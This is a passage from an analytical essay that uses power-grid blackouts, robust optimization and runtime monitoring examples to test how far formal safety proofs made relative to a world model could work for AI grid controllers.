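The Task Force's final report compared the 2003 blackout with seven earlier disturbances, from 1965 to 1999, and listed eight recurring factors. Several match the kinds above, including uncoordinated relays and operators who could not see the whole system. Others, such as poor training, concern organizations more than models. The Task Force counted only three features of the 2003 blackout as new: poor visibility between regions, the failure of a control system, and the lack of an adequate backup for it.

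One of the recurring factors was also present in the Spanish blackout. In most of the earlier events, generators supplied less reactive power than the operators' studies assumed, and some ran at a fixed power factor, so they did not support a falling voltage. Investigators had already recommended showing operators each generator's reactive reserve in real time when ENTSO-E's panel recommended much the same for Spain in 2026. In both cases, planners had assumed more voltage control than the generators provided, although the American generators failed to hold the voltage up and the Spanish ones failed to hold it down.

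The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, sorts uncertainty in the risk models of nuclear plants into three more abstract types. Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers such as failure rates. Model uncertainty arises when experts have no agreed way to represent something. Completeness uncertainty comes from risks that the model leaves out, and the NRC separates known omissions from unknown ones. Analysts can often handle a known omission by calculating its worst case, but they have to rely on safety margins for unknown ones.

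Many of the gaps in the table are known omissions in this sense. NRC's reasons for such omissions include limited resources and a belief that the omitted factor contributes negligibly to risk. New Zealand discounted magnetic storms for the second reason. Mistaken information about a system's current state does not clearly fit NRC's scheme, probably because a nuclear risk model describes a plant in general and not its condition at a particular moment.

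NRC's guidance also covers a form of dependence that is easy to miss. If analysts estimate several failure rates from the same data, an error in the data affects all of them. Suppose two pumps share a failure rate p, which is either 1% or 19% with equal probability. The average is 10%, so multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance that both pumps fail. The correct figure is the average of p²:

(0.01² + 0.19²) / 2 ≈ 1.8%

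The pumps don't influence each other. The extra risk comes entirely from the analyst's ignorance of p. Texas had the same problem on a larger scale, because many plants' stated temperature limits were wrong in the same direction.

*Don't know, can't know* (2011) divides uncertainty into five levels. Three are inside the model (events, parameters and the choice of model), and two are outside it (inadequacies the modelers acknowledge and inadequacies they don't know about). It also treats uncertainty as a relation that has an "owner", which fits the 2003 blackout well. PJM could confirm the outage of the Stuart–Atlanta line by telephone, while the same outage was an unrecognized error in MISO's model.

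### Were these normal accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Perrow held that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others. Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On* that the grid is tightly coupled because plants have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it.

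The AWS outage fits the theory best, because several features meant to make the system more reliable combined to make it fail. Perrow's examples include a Michigan reactor that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant.

The theory fits the whole table less well because it implies that nobody could have foreseen the accident, and in eight cases someone knew the missing fact. Knowing that fact didn't always mean foreseeing the accident, however. For example, IID had worked out most of the 2011 sequence without realizing that a line in Arizona could start it.

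Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties but reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can instead simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Engineers can also prepare for an outcome without predicting its causes, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. Load shedding worked this way in Texas.

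In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its concepts badly. The grid illustrates the second point. Brown classifies it as tightly coupled, while Dulac and colleagues include utility grid management among systems that they say are neither tightly coupled nor interactively complex by Perrow's definitions.

### What a list of disasters can't show

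All thirteen failures are in the table because something went badly wrong. People rarely investigate models that work, so the table can't show how often a given gap ends in disaster. At least one kind of gap seems to do so rarely. No customer lost power because of the long failures of control-room tools that companies reported to NERC in 2024.

In its first report on the 2003 blackout, the Task Force blamed operators in two control centers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Electrical Blackouts* responds that similar problems are common at other power companies. If three-quarters of utilities had overgrown trees under some line, investigators would find such trees after most blackouts even if trees never caused one. Investigators did trace individual line failures near Cleveland to trees, but another utility can't infer from this how dangerous its own trees are.

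Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Lerner (2014), in *What's wrong with the electric grid?*, recalls that John Casazza, a former utility executive, predicted in 1998 that deregulation would increase the risk of blackouts. The warning was too general to give FirstEnergy's operators anything specific to fix, though it looks impressive after the 2003 blackout. NERC's assessment for the summer of 2003 did not list Ohio as an area of particular concern.

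"Known to someone" is an easy test to pass, because among thousands of engineers at hundreds of companies, someone will have known almost any relevant fact. A more useful test is whether the knowledge had reached the people who could use it. The evidence that it had is strongest for the two winter storms, because official inquiries had already published the missing facts and recommended action.

Even a random sample of thirteen could miss failures that involved something unknown to science. If a share q of all such failures involved an unknown of this kind, the chance of finding none in thirteen would be (1 − q)^13, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 21%. This table would therefore not be very surprising even if one failure in five involved such an unknown.

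### The heavy tail of blackout sizes

Statistics on all reported blackouts avoid some of this bias because they include events that nobody investigated in depth. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analyzed NERC's records from 1984 to 2006. They found that the probability of a blackout larger than x follows a power law once x is large enough:

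P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α)

For load shed on the western grid, α was 0.98, give or take 0.10. If α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are one-tenth as frequent. This is called a heavy tail because very large events remain a realistic possibility. If the probability fell exponentially with size, the largest blackouts would practically never happen.

The tail has a large effect on expected loss. With α at 1, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts account for as much lost load as those of 100 to 1,000, because they are a tenth as common and ten times as large. Large blackouts also tend to last longer, so Carreras and colleagues assumed that cost rises with size to the power of 1.5. On that assumption, western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000. If cost rises only in proportion to size, the ratio falls to about 2.7. The cost figures are rough,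 but the larger blackouts carry more risk under either assumption.

Averages are a poor guide to blackout sizes. Carreras and colleagues estimated that western blackouts above 100 megawatts had a mean size of about 1,500 megawatts and a standard deviation of 4,500. With about five such blackouts a year, a one-year average would fall within 500 megawatts of the true mean only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only about half the time. A decade without a very large blackout is therefore weak evidence that a grid's models are good.

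Researchers disagree about why the tail is heavy, and the answer affects how much improving the models would help. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, found the data consistent with a system that drifts toward the edge of failure on its own. On a grid, growing demand uses up spare capacity, and engineers add capacity after failures. If this explanation is right, operators may gradually use up the margin that a better model gives them.

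*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* confirms the heavy tail but argues that the waiting times between blackouts don't match this theory. Carreras and colleagues answered in 2016 that waiting times reflect whatever triggers blackouts, not how the grid responds. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) traces the tail to the sizes of cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, and blackouts that include them are far larger too. If so, better models could make blackouts rarer without changing the shape of the tail. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) try to reconcile the power law with simulations in which blackouts are either very small or very large.

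The newest data, from local distribution networks, show similar tails. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) found α from 0.73 to 1.47 for customer costs at five American utilities. At four of the five, estimating the mean cost of a large event would take at least 100 times as many events as estimating the mean of the logarithm of that cost equally well.

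A later study, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026), covers six years at one northeastern utility. It measures each event by its number of line outages, and the largest event had 1,540. A lower α means a heavier tail. For events that the utility attributed mainly to weather, α was 0.5, compared with 1.03 for trees and 2.51 for other causes. Weather therefore produced the most extreme range of sizes, as one would expect of a cause that damages many lines at once, but its estimate is based on only 29 events.

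*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) argues that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet. If blackout sizes follow a power law with α = 1, half of all blackouts larger than the current record would be at least twice its size, until the size of the grid sets a limit. An operator who treats the worst event on record as the worst case could therefore underestimate the worst case by a wide margin.

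## How much conservatism would have covered these events, and at what cost

The worst blackout on record may not be the worst possible, so planners could require their plans to survive something worse. This costs money even when conditions are normal, and if the requirement is too strict, no plan can meet it. It also would not have prevented several of the failures described so far, because the operators' models left out the relevant quantity entirely, so no one could have widened its range.

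### Budgets for how much can go wrong

Robust optimization looks for the cheapest plan that works under every condition in an uncertainty set. The simplest set gives each uncertain quantity a range and lets all of them take their worst values together, which is usually too cautious. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) proposed a way to adjust how cautious the plan is. The planner chooses a budget, Γ, and the plan has to work when any Γ of the n uncertain quantities take their worst values. The N-1 rule applies the same idea to equipment failures, with Γ set to one.

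If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of breaking a given limit is at most

exp(−Γ² / 2n)

With 100 uncertain quantities, a budget of 30 keeps this chance to about 1%. This is much less conservative than protecting against all 100, but the 1% figure assumes that the quantities vary independently. A shared cause such as cold can push far more than 30 of them the wrong way at once.

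Some models also limit how long a shortfall can last. *Two-Stage Robust Unit Commitment for Co-Optimized Electricity Markets* (2018) describes uncertainty sets that limit how many hours each wind or solar plant can fall short of its forecast. A tight limit would exclude a storm like the one in Texas, where about 34,000 megawatts of generation stayed unavailable for more than two days.

Caution can cost little in ordinary conditions. In *Efficient Robust Dispatch of Combined Heat and Power Systems* (2020), an uncertainty budget of 10 lowered the expected cost from $65,265 to $64,362, or 1.4%, and the plan broke a limit in 3.5% of simulated cases. But all million simulated cases came from the predicted ranges, so they did not test conditions outside them. In *Commitment and Dispatch of Heat and Power Units* (2015), profit kept falling as the uncertainty set widened, while protection against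 unmet heat demand stopped improving at about three standard deviations.

### A dispatch problem that runs out of plans

Suppose a city has twelve power plants of 100 megawatts each and expects to need 800 megawatts. The plants take hours to start, so operators have to decide which ones to run before they know what will happen. Eight of them cost $3,000 an hour each to run, and four old ones cost $8,000. The uncertainty set allows up to Γ running plants to fail and demand to exceed the forecast by up to d megawatts. The number of running plants, N, then has to satisfy

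100 × (N − Γ) ≥ 800 + d

| Plants that may fail (Γ) | Extra demand (d) | Plants running | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | $24,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | $32,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | $40,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | $48,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 12 | $56,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 13 | No feasible plan |

Each step costs another $8,000 an hour, until the plan needs a thirteenth plant and only twelve exist. No plan then passes the verifier, so the guarantee that every passing plan is safe holds only vacuously.

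The planner can't learn from the budget how likely three failures are. Suppose that, according to records, each plant is out 5% of the time. If the plants fail independently, three or more of the twelve will be out about 2% of the time. But each plant would have the same 5% outage rate if three plants, chosen at random each time, failed together 20% of the time and none failed otherwise.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes a way to plan under this kind of ignorance. The planner defines an ambiguity set, meaning all the probability distributions that fit the available information, and picks the plan that does best under the worst of them. A planner who knows only the individual failure rates has to assume a 20% chance of a shortage. The records are also consistent with all twelve plants failing together 5% of the time, so without evidence about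 how the plants' failures depend on each other, nobody could certify a chance of a shortage below 5%, however many plants of this kind the city built.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to handle Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. A verifier can use a set of probabilities instead. If experts can say only that severe cold comes on 1% to 5% of winter days and causes a shortage on 20% to 60% of those days, the chance that cold causes a shortage on a given winter day is between 0.2% and 3%, and the verifier has to use 3%. If the experts can't rule out any probability between 0 and 1, the upper bound is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous again.

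### How far Texas would have had to widen its range

ERCOT's worst published scenario for the winter of 2020–21 left 1,352 megawatts to spare. Using the same 82,513 megawatts of resources, the table replaces its demand and outage figures with those that FERC and NERC give for the storm:

| Megawatts to spare | Outages of 13,953 (scenario) | Outages of 34,000 (storm) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of 67,208 (scenario) | 1,352 | −18,695 |
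| Demand of 76,819 (storm) | −8,259 | −28,306 |

Widening only the demand range or only the outage range would have revealed a shortage, but not its full size. To show that, the scenario would have had to allow for twice as much extra demand and 4.8 times as many extra outages at the same time, both measured from ERCOT's normal winter forecast. The resulting deficit of 28,306 megawatts is larger than the 20,000 megawatts that ERCOT shed, probably in part because it combines peak demand with a two-day average of outages.

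The storm made 41% of the planned resources unavailable. If new plants had failed at the same rate, Texas would have needed about 130,700 megawatts in total to cover the deficit, or 48,000 more than it had. At an illustrative $1 million per megawatt, the additional plants would have cost $48 billion.

Keeping the existing plants running would have achieved nearly as much. With outages at ERCOT's normal winter level of 8,616 megawatts, the deficit would have been 2,922 megawatts, and customers had already agreed to cut their use by 2,764 megawatts on request. Freeze protection brings actual outages closer to the original uncertainty set, so planners don't have to buy capacity to cover a wider one.

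### What winterizing costs

Golding, Kumar and Mertens, in *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, compared the cost of preparing for such cold with the cost of the outage. They measured the outage's cost mainly by the value of lost load, an estimate of what missing electricity costs the people who needed it. They used values of $6,733 per megawatt-hour for firms and $117.60 for households. With an average of about 14,000 megawatts shed over 70.5 hours, the total came to $4.3 billion. If such cold comes once a decade, Texas could justify spending up to $430 million a year to prevent the loss.

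They estimated these costs of prevention:

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Equipment for new oil and gas wells | $85 million to $200 million a year |
| Equipment for all 162 gas-fired power plants | Up to $95 million in total |
| Factory-installed blade heating for a wind turbine | $400,000 per turbine |

Retrofitting blade heating to Texas's 13,000 existing turbines was infeasible, though better coatings and lubricants would prevent most icing at lower cost. If we exclude the turbines and spread the gas plants' cost over ten years, the upper cost figures total about $210 million a year, roughly half of what it would be worth spending to avoid the lost load.

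The conclusion depends on how often such cold returns and which losses count. If winterizing prevented the whole $4.3 billion loss, it would pay for itself as long as such a storm came at least once every 20 years. If it prevented $80 billion, the low estimate of the total economic loss, one storm every 380 years would be enough. FERC and NERC quote a comment on a cold-weather standard proposed after the 2011 freeze, to the effect that another winter event of that size might not come for 30 years. On that assumption, and counting only the $4.3 billion, winterizing would not have been worth the money, but the next such event came after ten years.

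The household estimate of the benefit values electricity at 11.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly an ordinary retail price, so it gives almost no weight to going without heat in a freeze. FERC and NERC point out that it also places no value on the lives lost. However, winterizing would not have prevented every loss, which lowers the benefit under both estimates. *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events* (Golding 2023) reports that Texas power plants and gas facilities still failed in the cold of December 2022, after the state had introduced new standards, though there were no rolling blackouts. Even if winterizing prevented only half the damage, the break-even interval would be about 10 years on the household estimate and 190 years on the other, so the case for winterizing is strong unless one counts only the household estimate.

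### Cases that needed a new variable

In Québec, a wider range would have helped only with the protection limit on the compensators. It would have been a poor remedy in the network studies, because covering the event there would have meant planning for the loss of all seven compensators at once, and operators would probably have had to send much less power south in every season. A model that connected magnetic storms to harmonics, and harmonics to relays, would have pointed to a cheap change of settings.

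In the 2003 blackout, one line near Cleveland failed at 44% of its rating. To cover that failure with a wider safety margin, operators would have had to assume that any line might fail at 44%, which would have removed more than half the network's usable capacity. If their model had included the clearance between each line and the trees, they could have restricted only the lines in danger.

In 2011, Arizona's own studies did not represent the path through IID's transformers, so no range of demand or generation in them would have exposed the overload. If they had included that path, a very small margin would have been enough.

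A wider range would have helped most in Spain. Red Eléctrica could have planned for its ten scheduled plants to absorb less reactive power than the rules required, and the European panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves could have prevented the cascade. But it would have been difficult to choose how many plant failures to plan for. If each plant met its reference 75% of the time, independently of the others, planning for up to five failures would have covered 98% of cases. By Red Eléctrica's account, most of the ten fell short, which is more than five. Nor could anyone have assigned a range to the relays that tripped too early or the unobserved rooftop systems without first including them in the model.

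New unmodeled conditions keep appearing. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026), which studies grids that supply AI data centers, notes that reliability organizations have begun to report large customers unexpectedly cutting their demand, which disturbs frequency and voltage. An uncertainty set that contains only plant failures and extra demand does not cover these cuts, however wide it is.

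### A small model error over many days

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of such omissions. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the system really stays safe is then at least

(1 − ε)^n

Take a grid that meets one unmodeled, system-wide condition every 20 years on average. Counted in days, ε is about 1/7,305. Over one year the bound is

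(1 − 1/7,305)^365 ≈ 0.95

and over ten years it is

(1 − 1/7,305)^3,652 ≈ 0.61

A stronger proof doesn't change these numbers, because they describe how likely the proof's premises are to hold. Counting in hours doesn't change them either, since ε shrinks as n grows. Issuing a new certificate every month helps only if the renewal process finds the error. Otherwise, each month's bound would be 0.996, and 120 of them multiply to the same 0.61. To reach 0.99 over ten years, the unmodeled conditions would have to occur about 1,000 years apart.

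The formula gives a lower bound on safety, so the grid's chance of failing could be lower than 39%. A grid often survives conditions that its model left out. If only one such condition in five causes a violation, the ten-year bound rises to about 0.90. The formula also requires the chance of error to stay below ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. Without that condition, the best guarantee is 1 − nε, or 0.5 over ten years.

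The 20-year interval is an assumption, and estimating it better takes many years of operation. Even after 20 years without an unmodeled condition, a grid's operators can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.15 a year. At that rate, the ten-year bound is 0.22.

### Promising less

Engineers can weaken the specification outside the original set of conditions instead of preparing for a wider set. Dalrymple and colleagues do this for their autonomous vehicle. For a grid, the weaker specification could allow load shedding but not uncontrolled collapse.

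Allowing load shedding makes the impossible row of the dispatch problem feasible. With three plants out and 200 megawatts of extra demand, the operators run all twelve remaining plants and shed 100 megawatts. If the specification allows up to 300 megawatts of load shedding, the city can survive five failures. If it allows any amount, operators can always comply by disconnecting everyone, which makes the guarantee worthless.

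Texas met the weaker specification in 2021 because the grid did not collapse, but 246 people died by the state's final count. A useful fallback specification would therefore also have to limit how long any customer stays disconnected in freezing weather and require protection for the circuits that supply gas facilities.

The backup controller should rely on as few assumptions as possible. Automatic load shedding comes close because it needs only a frequency measurement, but it assumes that removing load helps, which was false in Spain. A simple backup for rising voltage would have connected the idle shunt reactors there, which is close to what the European panel recommended. The two backups would also need a rule for when frequency falls while voltage rises, as happened there in the final seconds.

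### What a monitor would have seen

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that accurate prediction is not enough for safety assurance, and that a system also has to keep checking whether its operating assumptions still hold. Most of the failures offered at least one assumption that a simple runtime monitor could have tested:

| Case | Assumption to test | When it visibly failed | Time left to act |
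|---|---|---|---|
| Québec, 1989 | Transformers are not saturated | Probably the evening before, when the voltage became unstable | Probably hours |
| AT&T, 1990 | Neighbors stay up when a switch returns | After the first restart | Seconds |
| Northeast, 2003 | A test alarm arrives | About 2:15 p.m. | About 110 minutes before the uncontrolled cascade |
| Arizona–California, 2011 | IID can lose either transformer | 44 minutes before the line tripped | About 45 minutes |
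| Texas, 2021 | Demand stays below 67,208 megawatts | By 8 p.m. on February 14 | More than 5 hours before the first load shedding |
| Rogers, 2022 | Core routers have memory to spare | After staff deleted the filter | Under 2 minutes |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Plants absorb the reactive power expected of them | Before the voltage left its permitted range | Unclear |
| Optus, 2025 | A test emergency call connects | At the first test after the change | None for the first calls, but the fault lasted almost 14 hours |
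| AWS, 2025 | The plan about to go live is newer than the current one | At the moment of installation | None, but the software could have refused the step |

In Texas, weather forecasts gave a much earlier warning than demand did, and plant failures could have given another. Some units were already freezing between February 8 and 13. Comparing the temperature at each failure with the unit's stated limit would probably have shown, before the worst of the cold arrived, that the limits were unreliable. The same check would have worked in Winter Storm Elliott.

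A monitor helps only if a person or backup controller acts on its warnings. If monitors and backups together handle 80% of the unmodeled conditions in the 20-year example, the ten-year bound rises from 0.61 to about 0.90, the same as if the conditions occurred once a century. But a monitor that warns too often adds expense. Responding to every transformer warning from IID's software in the summer of 2011 would have meant running more expensive plants on days when nothing failed.

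### What engineers can verify today

Grid operators already have a use for verified AI control. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project under ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to coordinate the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect over the next decade. Central dispatch can't handle that many devices. Learning-based control could, but grid operators aren't adopting it because it lacks safety guarantees.

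Verifying a single prediction is the easier problem. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to choose a grid's operating point up to 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver, and calculated an upper bound on how far each network's choices could violate the grid's limits. On their largest test grid, which had 793 buses (the points where lines, plants and customers connect), including the worst case in training reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times.

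That is a large improvement, but a bound of 0.35 still guarantees almost nothing. On a 400-kilovolt grid, it would allow the voltage to go 140 kilovolts past its limit. In Spain, the voltage at one plant was about 9 kilovolts over the limit a few seconds before the collapse. The trained network's true worst case may be much better than the bound, since the largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05. The guarantee also covers only loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, so it would not apply on a day of record demand.

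Control over time is harder to verify. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) built a filter that changes a controller's commands as little as possible to keep frequency and voltage within limits. They then computed a set guaranteed to contain every state the grid could reach. Their largest certified case was a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and ten generators. The calculation took about eight minutes and guaranteed that frequency would stay within limits for 2.5 seconds while demand rose by 2% and stayed within 1% of its forecast.

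Both limits of the dispatch problem also appeared in tests of the voltage filter. The original uncertainty set restricted how fast demand could change, but on a smaller grid it still allowed swings of about 4,000 times the normal load, so the researchers narrowed it to a band around the forecast. When they raised demand by 15% or 20% on the 39-bus grid, the controls were too weak to keep every voltage within limits, so no certificate was possible. The filter still cut the worst violation by a factor of 5.6 at 15% and prevented a simulated collapse at 20%.

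Size is another obstacle. The preparatory calculation for a 140-bus version did not finish in a practical time, and the model of the eastern North American grid in 2004 had more than 55,000 lines and transformers. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) verifies small grids rigorously and tests medium-sized ones by experiment. It describes a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized grids as "almost assured". The experiments may be good engineering evidence, but they do not prove that guarantee. Albustami and colleagues suggest dividing a large grid into parts and verifying each one, which would need sound contracts between the parts, like those missing in 2011.

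Their certificates also leave out protection logic and the hard limits on equipment. Protection relays disconnected the compensators in Québec, the overloaded lines in Ohio and many of the power plants in Spain.

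## Do these failures count against proofs made relative to a world model?

Researchers can now compute certificates for grid controllers, but these leave out the protection relays that disconnected so much equipment in Québec, Ohio and Spain. Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect gaps like this in any proof about the physical world. Supporters point out that none of the operators in these failures had a proof.

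Grids are a fair test of the disagreement because supporters of the approach chose them. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, thinks the approach works best in fields with solid science and little chaotic behavior, and gives electrical grids as an example. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended for anyone to specify formally what is safe. Engineers design grids, fill them with instruments and run them under detailed rules, so if nobody can write an adequate model of a grid, the prospects for less orderly systems are poor.

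### Is the physical world too complex to model?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for proofs to give the same certainty about it. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of the landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

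The blackouts support some of Dickson's reasons much better than others. One reason is complexity. In 2022, for example, simulating a single very simple cell for 20 minutes was near the limit of what researchers could do. That kind of complexity was not the main problem on the grids. Engineers had good equations for the flow of power, and none of the thirteen failures depended on a fact unknown to science.

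Dickson also argues that collecting data on a system's starting state is often the hardest part of modeling it. That fits what happened in 2003, when one wrong entry for a line in southern Ohio disabled MISO's calculations for its whole region.

These failures best fit Dickson's point about identity, that someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to establish that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Many Texas power plants froze at temperatures above their stated operating minimums, and some Spanish generators had relays set to disconnect them at voltages below the level they were required to withstand.

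Dickson adds that proofs about physical systems would be so valuable that, if they were practical, examples should already exist. A storm that cost Texas an estimated $80 billion or more gave grid operators a reason to want one. But until recently, a formal proof took so much expert labor that few organizations could afford it. Because AI can now do much of that labor, the lack of examples is weaker evidence that such proofs are impractical.

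### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the paper's framework has "just moved" the safety problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modeling, which means listing the specific things that could go wrong and asking why they would or wouldn't happen.

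Moving a problem can be worthwhile if it makes the problem easier to inspect. ERCOT's winter assessment is a small example. It listed demand, outages and wind as separate numbers, so FERC and NERC needed only subtraction to find the scenario in which Texas ran short of power. They did this after the storm, but anyone with the assessment could have done it before.

It is not clear that threat modeling would have done better. New Zealand's grid operator considered magnetic storms and gave plausible reasons for dismissing them. Before the 2011 San Diego blackout, IID's staff had worked out most of the sequence that caused it, but had not considered that it could start with the loss of a line in Arizona. A list of threats can be incomplete in the same way as a model, although it takes much less work to write.

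Hatfield-Dodds has also objected that runtime monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but the framework's guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Still, the objection shows that the word "guaranteed" can mislead people who don't know about this condition.

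### Sound but not exact

Hatfield-Dodds's more serious doubt is whether anyone can build a sound overapproximation that isn't vacuous. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being precise, and that modelers can often ignore fine detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation. The paddle's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but the engineers represented it well enough with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, though none against advanced players. But Ammann concedes that this simplification had no certified limit on its error, so the example is evidence that rough models can be useful, not that they can be sound.

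Soundness requires a reason to believe that reality can't go outside the model. On a grid, physics supplies some of those reasons. For example, current divides among parallel lines according to their impedance. But many of the premises that failed were promises or records people had made: a line's rating, a plant's minimum temperature, a relay's setting, the list of equipment in service. The laws of electricity can't establish that these are accurate, because they depend on what people did, such as whether an owner insulated a pipe.

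A modeler who distrusts all such records has to allow for any plant failing at any time, which soon rules out every plan. Whether a model can be both sound and useful therefore depends on how many of the records someone can confirm by inspection. Neither Ammann nor Hatfield-Dodds can settle that by argument, and the answer probably differs between a microchip factory and a gas field in a Texas winter.

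Ammann also describes a weaker proof, in which the verifier shows only that a simple backup could still rescue the grid, not that the AI controller always keeps it safe. The proof has to cover only the next two or so steps, and the backup takes over if the next step would put the grid beyond rescue. This makes the calculation easier, but the guarantee depends more on an accurate model of the backup. In Spain, automatic load shedding raised the voltage, so a verifier that relied on load shedding as the backup would have certified states from which the grid could not be rescued.

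In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who specialize in justifying confidence in safety-critical systems, call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They prefer defense in depth, in which layers of simpler, conventionally engineered systems guard the AI. They warn that many disasters come from interactions between parts that each work correctly, often because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The 2011 blackout fits that description well, but it also shows a risk in their remedy. The scheme at San Onofre was a simple, conventional guard, and it cut off San Diego because nobody had studied its effect on the wider grid.

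### Did anyone check the explicit assumptions?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complaint about world models by arguing that it applies to every safety strategy. Any strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but making an assumption explicit helps only if somebody then checks it. Grid operators wrote down many of theirs:

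| Assumption | Where it was written | Did anyone test it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Sammis–Star can carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes in an emergency (2003) | FirstEnergy's ratings | Three other operators used 1,076, and the figures still differed on the day |
| Nearly every plant outside IID's territory is running (2011) | IID's summer model | No, although one large outage was on a public website |
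| Plants can run down to a stated temperature (2021) | Owners' records | Not well, since 81% of freeze-related outages happened above it |
| Conventional plants absorb the reactive power that the rules require (2025) | Spain's grid rules | Nobody enforced it |
| A 100-year magnetic storm averages no more than 8 volts per kilometer | NERC's benchmark | Yes, outside researchers disputed it and regulators ordered a supplement |

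The benchmark for magnetic storms drew a serious challenge because it was a number in a public rule, its derivation was published, and the regulator had to respond to objections. Rivera and Backhaus could repeat the analysis with other methods, while nobody outside FirstEnergy could do the same for its line ratings. The defense of explicit assumptions is therefore strongest where the assumptions are public and someone has the means and standing to object. Even with that scrutiny, experts still disagree about whether the supplement is high enough.

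Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can predict the world well enough to do that, an adequate world model must be possible. But a model good enough to find one harmful plan that works may not be good enough to rule out every harmful plan, as a verifier must. Harm also doesn't always require a model, since the technician who set off the 2011 blackout didn't need one of the grid.

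A specification can also have gaps. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), published five weeks after the Iberian blackout, used it to argue for mathematical guarantees on grids. One of the paper's sample requirements was "never let voltage drop below X level". Investigators later reported that excessive voltage had caused the collapse. A controller proved to meet that requirement could have let the voltage rise until generators tripped. The requirement was only an illustration, and Spain's actual rules did set an upper limit, but it shows how naturally people specify the danger they have in mind.

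### What a proof would have added

None of the failed models was a proof, and this matters because a simulation can run with assumptions that nobody has stated. A program that calculates flows will treat a line as available up to its rating whether or not anyone has thought about trees. In a formal proof, the checker accepts a conclusion only if every premise is on the page. To prove that the grid around Cleveland would survive the loss of any line, an engineer would have had to write something like this:

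for every line, if the current is at or below the rating, the line stays in service

An auditor who read that premise might have asked what else could trip a line, but might also have accepted it because it sounds like the definition of a rating. A proof makes its premises visible without necessarily giving people a reason to doubt them.

The number of premises is also a problem. The 2004 model of the eastern grid had 55,000 lines and transformers. If an auditor spent ten minutes checking each one's rating, the work would take about 9,200 hours, or four and a half years for one person working full-time. Many of the trees trimmed near the lines would grow back in that time, so some of the early checks could be out of date before the audit was finished.

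In other cases a proof would have been more useful. A proof that the whole southwestern grid survives the loss of the Arizona line would have had to state how much current IID's transformers could carry before they tripped, so someone would have had to look up the trip settings. But if APS had proved only that its own equipment stayed within limits, the proof could have succeeded without mentioning IID.

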